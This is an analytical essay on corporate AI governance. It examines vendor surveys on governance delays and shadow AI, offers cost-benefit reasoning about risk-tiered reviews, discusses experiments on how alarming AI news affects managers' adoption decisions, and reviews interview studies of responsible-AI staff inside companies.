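IBM published two surveys with the research firm Oxford Economics. IBM (2026) asked technology executives whether governance was keeping up with AI, and IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) asked the people in charge of AI about delays, among other things. In September, EY (2026) reported that companies' controls were lagging behind the autonomous systems they were deploying; EconoTimes gives the figures.

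| Sponsor | Respondents | Dates (2026) | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneTrust and Sapio Research | 1,200 senior decision-makers in eight markets, at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million | June–July | 96% had at least one AI initiative slowed or complicated by governance requirements; 33% saw unapproved AI use because approved tools or processes came too slowly |
| IBM | 1,667 executives responsible for AI | April–June | 75% said governance, risk or compliance delays "AI-driven action" |
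| IBM | 2,000 senior technology executives | January–April | 77% said AI adoption was outpacing governance; 70% said teams deployed technology faster than IT could track |
| EY | 202 senior AI executives | Published 15 September | 98% had formal AI governance policies; 47% had bypassed the process for an urgent deployment |

All three sponsors sell products or advice that help companies govern AI, so they benefit from reports that governance is inadequate. OneTrust also benefits from reports that governance is slow. In a June presentation, OneTrust (2026) warned that "programs that don't scale become bottlenecks for every new AI initiative" and advertised software that shows where approvals stall.

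IBM gives its 75% figure alongside the share of companies whose agents carry out actions across workflows, so "AI-driven action" could mean something an AI system does after launch, and the figure may not be about slow launches. At the bank, for example, the refund agent has to wait for the customer to confirm each refund in the bank's app, a governance delay that the engineers added deliberately to stop impostors.

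A survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton is even harder to interpret. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that 46% of respondents blamed governance or compliance barriers for AI projects that underperformed or failed, making this the most common explanation. Grant Thornton thinks the problem is too little governance, although the answer could also be read as a complaint about too much. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* adds that 78% of the nearly 1,000 American leaders surveyed were not fully confident that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. The 46% could include both projects stalled by a slow committee and projects stalled because nobody kept the records that a customer or regulator wanted to see.

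### What the 96% means

In OneTrust's survey, 96% of respondents said that governance had slowed or complicated at least one AI project, so the figure doesn't measure the share of projects that governance slows.

Suppose a company runs 20 AI projects in a year, and governance has an independent 15% chance of slowing each one. The chance that it slows at least one is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. If every company were like this one, OneTrust would get the result it did, even though governance had not slowed about 85% of projects.

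A company with 5 AI projects has a 96% chance of at least one delay if each project has a 47% chance of being delayed. With 50 projects, a 6% chance for each is enough. OneTrust surveyed fairly large organisations, many of which probably have a lot of AI projects.

Delays are not really independent, because the same committee often reviews everything a company does. The survey result would be the same if 96% of companies had a committee that slowed every project and the rest had no delays. For companies with 20 projects each, the result is compatible with governance slowing anywhere from about 5% to 96% of projects.

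"Slowed or complicated" could also mean anything from an extra form to a six-month wait. Some companies clearly have bigger problems than extra forms. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, based on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees, calls governance the biggest barrier to AI transformation across an organisation. It blames manual reviews and central approval boards, among other things, for not keeping up with how people use AI. Zapier sells automation software, so it has a reason to find fault with manual work.

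### How a low-risk project can wait six months

Large companies are often slow even without AI reviews. In *Transforming the Enterprise* (2026), a survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, 51% of respondents said their organisation took at least six months to get a new initiative of any kind from concept to execution. Only 12% said it took less than three months. A manager whose AI project takes eight months may blame the governance committee even if most of that time went on budgets, data or finding staff.

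Internal review committees do sometimes cause delays. For *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026) interviewed 17 leaders in 2025 at a global financial services firm they call FinCo. Employees had begun using unapproved AI tools in late 2022 to draft client messages and summarise reports. Alarmed executives responded with principles, a policy, review committees and a secure internal chatbot called FinGPT. The policy took almost a year and involved hundreds of people, and it was out of date by the time they finished it.

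FinCo rated proposals by risk, but the rating mostly determined which committee reviewed them. Regional committees met monthly to consider low- and medium-risk cases, and a corporate committee met quarterly to consider high-risk ones. One low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval. Employees needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to use FinGPT, although it already blocked outgoing internet traffic, recorded conversations and masked personal information.

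Much of a delay like this is spent waiting, which makes nothing safer. A proposal that arrives at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between meetings, or about two weeks for a monthly committee and six and a half for a quarterly one. If the team can't answer one of the committee's questions on the spot, the proposal waits another full interval. By contrast, the bank's testers spent their two weeks repeating the impostor attempts, which could show whether the agent still paid thieves.

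A review late in a project is especially disruptive, because the team may have to rebuild work it thought was finished. Another financial firm in van der Meulen and colleagues' research avoided this by placing a risk officer in its data platform team from the first day. The team later passed a full audit with no findings.

### Bypassed reviews and unapproved AI use

A slow review can also make a company less safe if people stop using it. At FinCo, frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors began selling directly to business leaders who had got nowhere with the committees. Unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, became more common than before the firm set up its governance, and the board then ordered a redesign.

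This is one firm's experience, as its own leaders remember it. AI tools were becoming better and more popular everywhere at the time, so some of the increase would probably have happened whatever the committees did. But OneTrust's 33% suggests that FinCo is not unusual, since those respondents specifically connected unapproved use to approved tools or processes that came too slowly. The figure doesn't show how much unapproved use there was, because a respondent could say yes whether one employee had pasted a memo into a public chatbot once or a whole sales department did it daily.

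Using an AI tool without permission is riskier than using the same tool with permission, because the company can't monitor what it doesn't know about. For example, an agent that a branch manager set up privately won't be in the bank's AI inventory.

The bypassed reviews in EY's figures were more deliberate. Almost every company in its September survey had a formal policy, but 47% had set the process aside when a deployment was urgent. This gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does is called decoupling. The 47% needs the same caution as the 96%, though. If each company had 20 projects, a chance of about 3% of bypassing the review on each project would be enough to produce that figure. An occasional exception may also be sensible, for example if a bank needs a new fraud detector during an attack and reviews it properly the following week.

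Many projects never reach a review. CIO Dive reports that in EY's March survey of American technology leaders, more than half of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight. In an earlier survey, EY (2025) found that two-thirds of companies let employees build or deploy their own AI agents, but only 60% of those companies had formal, organisation-wide policies for it. Slow committees can hardly explain the lack of oversight in the other 40%, because employees there had no formal, organisation-wide policy to get around.

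Both complaints, that governance slows AI down and that AI outpaces governance, can be true of the same company. Its official process may hold up a harmless prototype for months while another department launches a risky agent without telling anyone. Making that process stricter would delay the prototype further without stopping the agent.

### Whether governance pays

Consultants often respond to complaints about delay by saying that good governance improves results. KPMG's *AI trust and governance emerge as competitive edge* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim, under the heading "Governance, not technology, defines the winners". It summarises the same KPMG survey of more than 1,750 senior leaders in 20 countries, carried out in February. About 24% of their organisations had built AI risk management into both strategy and the technology lifecycle, 41% had a defined framework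 that was not fully part of strategy, 25% mostly reacted to incidents, and 10% left teams to manage risks independently. Respondents who reported stronger performance were more likely to have governance built into decisions and daily work.

This correlation doesn't show that governance caused the better results, because well-run firms may be more likely to have both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 firms are well run. Of these, 60% have integrated governance and 40% are top performers. Of the other 700, 10% have integrated governance and 10% are top performers. Suppose also that governance has no effect on performance within either group.

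Of the 250 firms that would then have integrated governance, 79 (32%) would be top performers, made up of 72 well-run firms and 7 others. Of the 750 firms without it, 111 (15%) would be top performers. Firms with integrated governance would be twice as likely to be top performers, even though governance had not improved their performance.

The cause could also run in the opposite direction, since a profitable company can afford more governance staff. KPMG lists "investment capacity" among the outcomes that go with good governance, but it is at least as likely to be a cause. KPMG also found more integrated governance in energy, cars and telecommunications, and any of these industries could have had a good year for unrelated reasons.

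KPMG's measure of performance is also weak. Respondents rated their own organisations, and someone proud of their company may score both its governance and its results generously. Only 28% of organisations measured any operational or revenue outcomes linked to trusted AI, so most respondents had little evidence of whether governance was helping. The release says that risk-led transformation "delivers" the highest performance gain, of 14%. The full report more carefully calls this an average self-reported improvement "associated with" such programmes, which cover risk management in general, not just AI reviews.

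IBM makes a similar claim with bigger numbers. In its survey of technology executives, organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance. They also had 18% higher operating margins and 16 times as many agents. If all these figures compare the same two groups, the organisations with built-in controls had about one twenty-first as many incidents per agent (0.75 ÷ 16). Controls may well help, but a gap that large suggests the organisations also differed in other ways, such as what they used their agents for.

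In IBM's survey of AI leaders, "high-impact" leaders scaled successful projects across the company in 8 months, compared with 13.5 for everyone else, and IBM links this partly to how they managed control. But IBM selected the high-impact group because their organisations reported stronger results, so it isn't surprising that their projects did well. The finding still shows that some companies combine speed with control. High-impact leaders were nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect an AI system without disrupting operations.

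### When a review is worth the delay

Whether a particular review pays depends on the project. A review is worth its delay if

*w* × *v* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *w* is the number of weeks of delay, *v* is what the project would earn or save each week, *p*₀ is the chance of a serious incident without the review, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *L* is the loss from the incident. The reviewers' own time would be an extra cost on the left.

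In the earlier example of the refund agent, whose figures are all invented, two more weeks of testing cost $20,000, and a serious flaw would let thieves take $1 million. If the tests would cut the chance of the theft from 5% to 1%, they would prevent an average loss of $40,000. That is more than the $20,000 cost, so the bank should wait. If the cost comes from losing $10,000 of savings for each week of delay, the bank should accept a delay of up to four weeks for tests this good.

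The same review would be over-cautious if the tests were worse or the wait longer. If two weeks of testing cut the risk only from 5% to 4%, it would save $10,000 on average but cost $20,000. If the agent first had to wait six and a half weeks for a quarterly committee, the wait alone would cost $65,000, more than the tests could save. The agent is equally dangerous in all these cases, so to justify a delay, a reviewer has to show that the review would reduce the risk, not just that the risk is serious.

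The hardest numbers to estimate are the two probabilities and the loss. GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business* says that 99% of companies in EY's 2025 survey reported losing money because of AI-related risks, about $4.4 million on average. The bank can't use that figure as the cost of one incident, because it is based on each company's own estimate of everything it lost, including from breaking AI regulations and from sustainability setbacks. IBM's technology executives reported an average of 54 agent incidents in a year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. Only 17% of these, about nine a year, were severe enough to take more than four hours to contain, so a reviewer who assumes that every incident will be a disaster will ask for too much testing.

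The weekly value is uncertain too, and product teams have a reason to exaggerate it. A two-week delay may only postpone the savings by two weeks, in which case the bank loses much less than $20,000. It loses the full amount if the agent will be obsolete by a fixed date, or if customers leave for a competitor during the delay.

### Matching the review to the risk

Suppose the bank has 20 AI projects, of which 2 are refund agents like this one and 18 are tools that summarise internal meeting notes. Each notes tool saves $2,000 a week. A two-week review of one notes tool would cost $4,000 in lost savings and cut the chance of a $50,000 leak from 2% to 1%, which is worth $500. A short form that takes half a working day would cost $200 in lost savings and, if it were half as effective as the full review, would be worth $250.

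| Policy | Cost of delay | Average losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week review for all 20 projects | $112,000 | $89,000 | −$23,000 |
| Two-week review for the agents, short form for the notes tools | $43,600 | $84,500 | +$40,900 |

The bank gives up only $4,500 of protection by using the short form, and its governance programme then saves more than it costs instead of losing money. The refund agents account for nearly all of the benefit of testing, so a manager who had seen only the uniform policy, which cost more than it saved, would be wrong to conclude that the bank should stop testing them.

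Scaling reviews to risk works only if staff can tell which projects are risky. If they mistook one of the refund agents for a low-risk tool, and the short form caught nothing, the net benefit would fall to $19,900. That would still be better than giving every project a two-week review, but it is an average, and the company would lose $1 million if the agent they missed was the one that failed.

Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a highly regulated organisation that reviews projects by risk. A committee fully examines high-risk projects. Medium-risk projects can go ahead on platforms with controls already in place, and teams with low-risk projects can use approved tools without asking. Staff sort the projects using a simple form, which reviewers can read without calling a meeting. The organisation also reassesses projects later because a notes tool, for example, can become much riskier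 if somebody connects it to customer accounts.

Built-in controls can replace some approvals. A healthcare organisation in the same research put software between its employees and its language models to record every exchange, check answers for invented information and block anything that broke its policies. Reviewers could then watch for problems and step in when necessary, instead of approving each use in advance. This works for mistakes that people can correct afterwards, but less well for the refund agent, since the bank may not get the money back from a thief.

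Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that companies record how long each decision takes and how many incidents occur. Longer decisions and more unapproved AI use are signs of too much governance, while more incidents or gaps in the records are signs of too little. A company could learn more by randomly assigning low-risk proposals to either a committee or the short form. If the projects reviewed by the committee launched two months later than the others and had no fewer incidents, the product managers' complaint would be justified for projects of that kind.

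## Whether alarm changes managers' and buyers' decisions

Worrying news about AI makes managers less willing to adopt it, at least in the minutes after they hear it. Two randomised experiments support this, one using news of job losses and the other news of regulation. Neither mentioned extinction or measured whether managers would oversee AI more carefully, so they are much better evidence about AI adoption than about governance adoption. There is less evidence about customers. Businesses seem willing to buy from a vendor with a reputation for caution, but it isn't clear how many sales result from that reputation.

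### News of job losses

Executives may decide that a company will use AI, but middle managers can speed up or stall its adoption in their own teams. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) tested how managers respond to good and bad news about AI. In November 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,995 American and British managers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

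Each manager watched one of three videos, all about two minutes long. The placebo video gave neutral facts about AI companies, such as where they are based. The productivity video reported, for example, that programmers with AI assistants finished coding tasks 56% faster. The displacement video reported that AI could automate over half the tasks in 46% of occupations, and ended by warning that adopting AI "could displace certain roles within your team".

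The managers then said how likely they were to start using new AI tools, increase their current use, reduce it, or avoid new AI in the next year. Merritt and colleagues combined the four answers into an index of intended adoption. They built similar indices for whether managers would argue for more AI at work, how they would change staff numbers, and whether they would argue for hiring. The table shows each video's effect compared with the placebo, in standard deviations, which measure how widely the placebo group's answers varied.

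| Index | Displacement video | Productivity video |
|---|---|---|
| Intended AI adoption | −0.43 | +0.03 |
| Arguing for more AI | −0.46 | +0.11 |
| Intended staff numbers | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Arguing for hiring | 0.00 | −0.07 |

The two largest effects are big for a two-minute video. If the answers follow a normal distribution, about 67% of the placebo group would score higher on intended adoption than the average manager who saw the displacement video, and about 68% would score higher on arguing for more AI.

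Few managers turned against AI, however. The displacement video raised the share who said they were very or extremely likely to avoid new AI altogether only from 7% to 11%. It had a larger effect on support for AI. In the placebo group, 44% said they were very or extremely likely to start using new AI tools, and the video lowered this by 12 percentage points. The share who would argue for expanding AI fell from 69% to 51%.

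Managers who watched the displacement video scaled back their plans for both AI and staffing. If they saw AI as a substitute for staff, they might have planned more AI and fewer employees. The drop in staffing plans came mainly from the American managers. Managers who had been expecting to hire cut their AI plans much more (−0.62) than those who had not (−0.26). Merritt and colleagues suggest that the video may have made managers more uncertain in general. If so, alarm might also make managers less willing to spend money on governance, although the study did not test this.

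Lower expectations of AI's benefits account for about 40% of the fall in intended adoption, and greater concern about its risks for about 30%. These shares are less reliable than the main result, because the survey asked about benefits and risks only after managers had stated their plans. Some managers may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had just said.

The productivity video had little effect, probably because about three-quarters of managers already thought AI was good for their team's work. Among managers whose teams did not use AI every day, the video increased willingness to argue for AI by 0.20 standard deviations, but it made no difference to managers whose teams did. The average effect of 0.11 is statistically significant by the usual test, but with four independent outcomes, a video that did nothing would produce at least one such result about 19% of the time.

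The result probably isn't due entirely to participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the productivity video's message was just as plain and it barely changed intended adoption. The displacement video also wasn't more convincing than the productivity video. Managers gave the two similar ratings for novelty, credibility, fairness and agreement, and rated both below the placebo.

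The bigger limitation is that managers answered right after watching the video, and Merritt and colleagues did not follow up to see what the managers did. At work, they would also hear from vendors, colleagues and executives who want AI soon, and the effect of one video might fade within days.

### News of regulation

The other experiment is older than ChatGPT, so its managers knew a very different technology. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than 1,000 American managers. An early version of the paper, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, explains that the managers worked in healthcare, transport or retail. Apart from a control group, each read about one of four kinds of regulation:

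- a general AI law, based on the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large firms assess their own AI systems
- rules from the regulator for the manager's own industry
- existing law, such as the law on negligence and discrimination
- a data privacy law, based on California's

All four kinds led managers to attach more importance to AI safety and accidents, but not to layoffs, according to the researchers' Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* All four also reduced the number of business processes in which managers intended to use AI. The general law reduced it by about 16%, a figure repeated by Larsen and Lee (2022) in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*. The average manager planned to use AI in about 3.4 processes, so the reduction was roughly half a process.

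The managers also divided an imaginary AI budget among six kinds of spending, giving about 15% to AI strategy on average. Every kind of regulation except the privacy law raised that share by two to three percentage points. Most of the increase came out of the budgets for employee training and AI software.

Spending on AI strategy is the closest measure of governance spending in either experiment, but it isn't very close. Cuéllar and colleagues say AI strategy includes ethical issues, but the survey described this spending as developing an AI strategy that fits the company's overall business strategy. A manager could choose it with either a review process or product launches in mind.

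The effects varied with firm size. Intended adoption fell more at firms with revenue below $10 million, although the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered only firms with receipts of at least $50 million or personal information on more than a million consumers. Managers at small firms may therefore have been reacting to the idea of regulation more than to anything the bill required of them. If so, exempting small firms from a law, as California's SB 53 does, may not stop their managers from worrying about it. Managers at large firms responded mainly to the reminder of existing law, which made them more aware of ethical issues and led them to plan to spend more on strategy.

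Intended adoption fell in healthcare and retail but not in transport. Larsen and Lee think this is because the American road safety regulator had been encouraging self-driving cars. That is plausible, but the comparison uses small samples. Even with 1,200 managers, an equal split across five groups and three industries would put only 80 in each combination.

It's also hard to tell how much of the response was alarm. A manager who plans less AI after reading about a law may be worried about an accident, a fine or the paperwork. The reminder of existing law is the most revealing case because it described rules that already applied to these companies. If it made managers more careful, they may have been giving those rules too little weight, and the fall in adoption may have been an improvement.

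### Why adoption is a poor guide to governance

An alarmed product manager might cancel the bank's refund agent, launch it after two more weeks of impostor tests, or launch it as planned despite being worried. Merritt and colleagues can't reliably distinguish the first two responses, because one of their options was to "reduce or slow down" the use of AI. Managers who wanted better tests and managers who wanted no agent could both have chosen it.

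Participants were asked whether ethical concerns about the workforce had become more important to managers, and whether firms should give more thought to employees' welfare when adopting AI. The displacement video raised an index of these two answers by 0.16 standard deviations, much less than it lowered intended adoption. The index does not measure plans to test software or keep an inventory of it.

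The experiments also cannot show how a warning of extinction would affect managers' decisions. Job losses are a familiar danger, and managers who watched the displacement video heard that their own decisions could put their staff out of work. An extinction warning might affect their plans less, because few managers could think that cancelling one chatbot would prevent extinction, or more, if it made AI as a whole seem reckless. Hoes and Gilardi tested such warnings on readers but did not ask them to make decisions for a company.

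*Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025) describes an experiment in which managers at Danish firms received information about AI's economic effects and its regulation. The information made them somewhat more likely to express concern, but did not significantly change which public policies they supported. Firms with extensive experience of AI were more likely to express concern about it and to oppose regulating it. So concern doesn't always lead to support for regulation, though a company that opposes regulation can still test its own systems well.

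A study by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group is more directly relevant to governance practices. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that managers reviewed an AI's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker rather than as software. The study shows that how people describe an AI system can change how closely managers check it, though it wasn't about alarm.

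### The missing experiment

A better experiment would measure what companies do after hearing a warning, and would record AI adoption and governance adoption separately. It should assign whole companies to groups, because colleagues talk to one another and a review involves several of them. Managers at each company would read one of four articles:

- a scientist's warning that AI could cause human extinction
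- a report of an ordinary failure, such as an agent that paid refunds to impostors
- an attack on safety advocates as "doomers"
- an article about something unrelated to AI

Every company would then get the same offer of free help listing its AI systems and testing the riskiest one. Six months later, researchers would inspect the inventories and test records instead of asking managers whether they took governance seriously. They would also count the AI systems each company had launched, because a company can avoid testing a system by cancelling it.

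If companies that read the extinction warning did less testing than those that read the unrelated article, and not just because they launched less AI, this would be good evidence that doomsday talk puts businesses off governance. If the attack on doomers reduced testing, calling people doomers would itself be harmful. If only the report of an ordinary failure made any difference, the public argument about extinction may matter little to most companies.

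The experiment would need to be large. Suppose 30% of the companies that read the unrelated article tested their riskiest system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% in another group, researchers would need about 350 companies in each group, or 1,400 in total. Detecting a rise to 35% would take nearly 1,400 in each group. Companies would also have to let outsiders see their records, and those that agreed might already be more careful than the rest.

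### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic has talked about AI's dangers more than most of its competitors. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that corporate buyers, engineers and investors take these warnings as a sign of diligence and think Anthropic's models are less risky than its rivals', while the general public hears mainly that AI is dangerous.

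Anthropic, for example, ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house, facial recognition in a crowd and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. By the 1930s, airlines had learned to leave mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements, in case these made people think of a crash.

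The comparison with airlines fits the public better than it fits business customers. Airlines can keep quiet about safety partly because passengers assume that regulators already enforce a high standard. A bank buying an AI agent to handle refunds can't assume this, so it has to ask the vendor how the agent behaves under attack. Even with the public, advertising safety doesn't have to scare buyers away from a product. Volvo has successfully advertised the safety of its cars for decades.

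Gioino supports the claim about the public with polls that show distrust of AI in general. They don't show that Anthropic's warnings caused the distrust, or that people trust Anthropic less than other AI companies. The polls also fit Amodei's explanation that people distrust AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

Anthropic's large revenue shows that a reputation for warning about AI doesn't stop businesses from buying, but the company might have sold just as much, or more, without the warnings. Revenue alone can't separate the effect of a company's reputation from the effect of its products' quality.

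Researchers could separate them by asking purchasing managers to choose between pairs of imaginary vendors whose prices, performance, audit results and public statements varied at random. The audit results and statements would need to vary independently, because a buyer might pay extra for a vendor whose agent had passed an outside test without caring what the vendor's chief executive said about extinction.

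Customers have much more reason to pay for a safe product than for a vendor's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. If a bank buys an AI agent that is less likely to pay impostors, it keeps money it would otherwise have lost. If the vendor also spends heavily on preventing a catastrophe, the bank gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and it gets that share even if it buys from someone else.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes accidents involving a company's product from other accidents. Market forces encourage companies to prevent the first kind, but give them too little reason to prevent catastrophes of the second kind. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of the second kind, because the victim had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents.

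### A reputation shared by the whole industry

After a serious accident, customers may not distinguish careful vendors from careless ones. Trout considers the aftermath of an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 partial meltdown at an American nuclear power station that hurt the reputation of nuclear power in general. If one AI developer's accident damages the reputation of all of them, each has less reason to pay for preventing accidents.

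Suppose an industry has ten developers of equal size, and a serious accident at any of them would cost the industry $10 billion in lost business, spread evenly. One developer could spend $200 million on safety and reduce the chance of an accident at its own laboratory by 10 percentage points. This would save the industry $1 billion on average, but the developer would save only $100 million, less than it spent. If all ten spent the $200 million, each would save about $1 billion. But each would do better still if it spent nothing and the other nine paid.

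The result changes if customers can tell who was responsible. If the developer that had the accident bore 60% of the lost business, the same spending would save it $600 million and be well worthwhile. Audits and public incident reports can therefore help a careful company commercially, because they give customers a reason not to blame it for another developer's failure. After the Hugging Face attack, customers could see whose agents were responsible. But a manager who remembers only that AI agents hacked a company may become warier of every vendor.

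A vendor's warnings can likewise harm other vendors. Gioino notes that Amodei has warned the public about job losses, the subject that made managers less willing to adopt AI in Merritt and colleagues' experiment. As an invented example, suppose a vendor has 20% of the market, and its warnings shrink the whole market by 5% but raise its own share to 22% because buyers find it more trustworthy. Its sales would rise by 4.5%, while its rivals' sales would fall by 7.4%. A vendor could therefore gain from warnings that are bad for the industry, and its rivals might resent the warnings even if they were true.

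Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would have to pay for a disaster, so it would have a reason to inspect each developer and charge careless ones more. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so may benefit from such a law. But Trout also acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking that protected the policyholder from liability without making anyone safer.

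## Which arguments for governance work inside companies

Governance staff at technology companies say they make the most progress when they can present a harm as a legal problem, a product fault or part of a crisis that executives already want to end. They say they make much less progress with general warnings that an AI system might hurt someone. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with these staff, who complain far more about deadlines, budgets and their lack of authority than about being seen as alarmist.

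### Low priority, but more formal

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or oversee AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is a common name in industry for governance work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work lower priority than developing and launching AI. Teams are short of people and money, and often have to fit their tests into whatever time the product schedule leaves. Leaders tend to push back when a review would cost money or delay a launch, and startups have the most trouble doing this work.

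This doesn't mean three-quarters of companies neglect governance. Many of the studies are based on interviews with the people who do governance work, and employees in most departments would say they need more staff.

Over the same period, governance practices became more formal. In the early studies, developers often discovered bias by chance or because one motivated colleague looked for it. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with dedicated roles, regular fairness tests and internal audits, and some employees' performance targets now include documentation. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they said the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. The two findings are compatible because a company can set up a review process and still understaff it.

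Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. The research is therefore useful for understanding what governance staff experience, but it is weak evidence about which arguments change a product team's mind. Most of it also concerns older kinds of AI, such as software that scores loan applicants, rather than chatbots or agents.

### Why a sound warning can fail

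Two of the interview studies explain in detail how product teams come to ignore warnings. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with AI ethics workers at technology companies, and on fieldwork from 2022. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 professionals at eight American technology companies between February and July 2023. Few companies used AI agents when these studies were done, but the obstacles they describe don't depend on the technology.

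One obstacle is that product teams see the harms as speculative. A product manager plans around features, revenue and dates, while the reviewer talks about something that may never happen. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that the case for ethics work was "not the same as saying this can contribute 20% to our main goal metric". Ali and colleagues spoke to someone who had interned at a company that made its money from users' attention. The intern had to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving out a safeguard than by adding it, but never saw proof that strong.

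Reviewers also seldom control the launch. An applied scientist whose team had three months to work on a major product recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had clear AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, but these gave the reviewers little power. Several interviewees accepted this arrangement. They thought their job was to supply good measurements, and that product managers should weigh those against cost and usefulness.

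When a reviewer prevents a harm, there is little evidence of it. In the earlier example of the refund agent, the bank would see no theft 95% of the time without the two weeks of tests and 99% of the time with them, so a manager looking back on a quiet year could hardly tell whether the tests had helped. The difference is easier to see across 20 such agents, where the chance of no theft at all would be 36% without the tests and 82% with them. But few reviewers have that many similar cases to cite in budget discussions.

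Without formal power, governance staff depend on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations disrupt. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

The result is decoupling, which can take two forms. In the first, a company doesn't follow its own policy. The bank might require impostor tests that nobody runs, just as EY's respondents bypassed reviews for urgent launches. In the second, the bank might run every test, learn that the agent pays impostors, and launch it unchanged. Sociologists call this means-ends decoupling, because the company carries out the practice without achieving its purpose. An auditor who checked only whether the bank had run its tests would miss this failure.

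### How much a doomsday reputation could explain

Deadlines, incentives and budgets can account for most of this without any help from a doomsday reputation.

| What governance staff report | Explanation without a doomsday reputation | What such a reputation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Teams call harms speculative | The harm from a new product is hard to measure before people use it | Teams might distrust even a measured failure rate |
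| Launches go ahead despite the findings | Product managers make the decision, and their targets reward launching | Managers might assume that the reviewer always objects |
| Companies lay off governance staff | The work brings in no visible revenue, and budgets shrink in a downturn | Executives might see the staff as campaigners |

The timing also suggests that the reputation is not the main cause. Deng and colleagues cite complaints from as early as 2019 that this work was given low priority, four years before the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. Governance became more formal after 2023, as the warnings grew louder. New laws and the arrival of ChatGPT could have hidden some of the damage the warnings did, but if the warnings had strongly deterred companies, there should be clearer signs of it.

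Privacy specialists and user experience designers aren't generally accused of predicting the end of the world, but Ahlawat and colleagues note that they have faced much the same struggle for influence over products.

The AI ethics workers mostly described their colleagues as "agreeable". One said that nobody had been hostile and that teams were just under pressure to launch. Exceptions included engineers who became defensive and a director who said there had never been a need to consult the company's fairness team. Academics had publicly criticised the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

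Some evidence suggests that the choice of words matters. One worker rarely used "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because the words were "loaded", and instead offered to help make a better product. Those words sound like a moral accusation rather than a prediction of extinction, but "safety" may have become loaded too since governments began dropping it from the names of their AI institutes.

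Neither study was designed to measure the effect of a doomsday reputation, and governance staff may not know what their colleagues say about them in private. The interviews also took place long before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. Judging from this indirect evidence, the reputation is probably a minor cause of the low priority. A company could test this by sending teams the same request for a two-week delay from the same reviewer, labelled "security" for some teams and "AI safety" for others.

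### Three arguments that moved product teams

The most effective argument, according to Ahlawat and colleagues, was that the law required the change. Some companies had whole teams documenting their models or reducing unfairness in ad delivery because legislation covered this work. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". The law turns a speculative harm into a definite one, since a regulator may object and the company knows roughly what a fine or lawsuit would cost.

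A law can have this effect before it comes into force. Deng and colleagues found that companies often write policies and hire governance staff because they expect regulation. If so, a government that drops a planned AI law may weaken the position of reviewers at companies that were preparing for it.

But a team may follow a rule carelessly. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at a startup with about ten people in development and related roles. The developers considered 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act, which the company was preparing for although its products were not high-risk. They took requirements seriously when these helped users or made their own work easier, but saw those that existed mainly for outside verification as box-ticking. The evidence is limited, because the study covers one small company and one of the researchers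 was also its AI governance officer. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer should explain what a legal requirement is for as well as pointing out that it exists.

Another argument was that harm makes a product worse. False answers and abusive language from a chatbot drive customers away, so a team has commercial reasons to fix them. One product manager gave the hypothetical example of racial bias in how a social media platform lets people earn money from their posts, calling it a "big trustbuster" that would threaten the platform's growth.

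Customers can strengthen this argument by asking for safer products. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining AI decisions won support once companies saw that customers wanted it. A bank that asks its vendor for the results of impostor tests gives the vendor's reviewers evidence of customer demand to show their managers.

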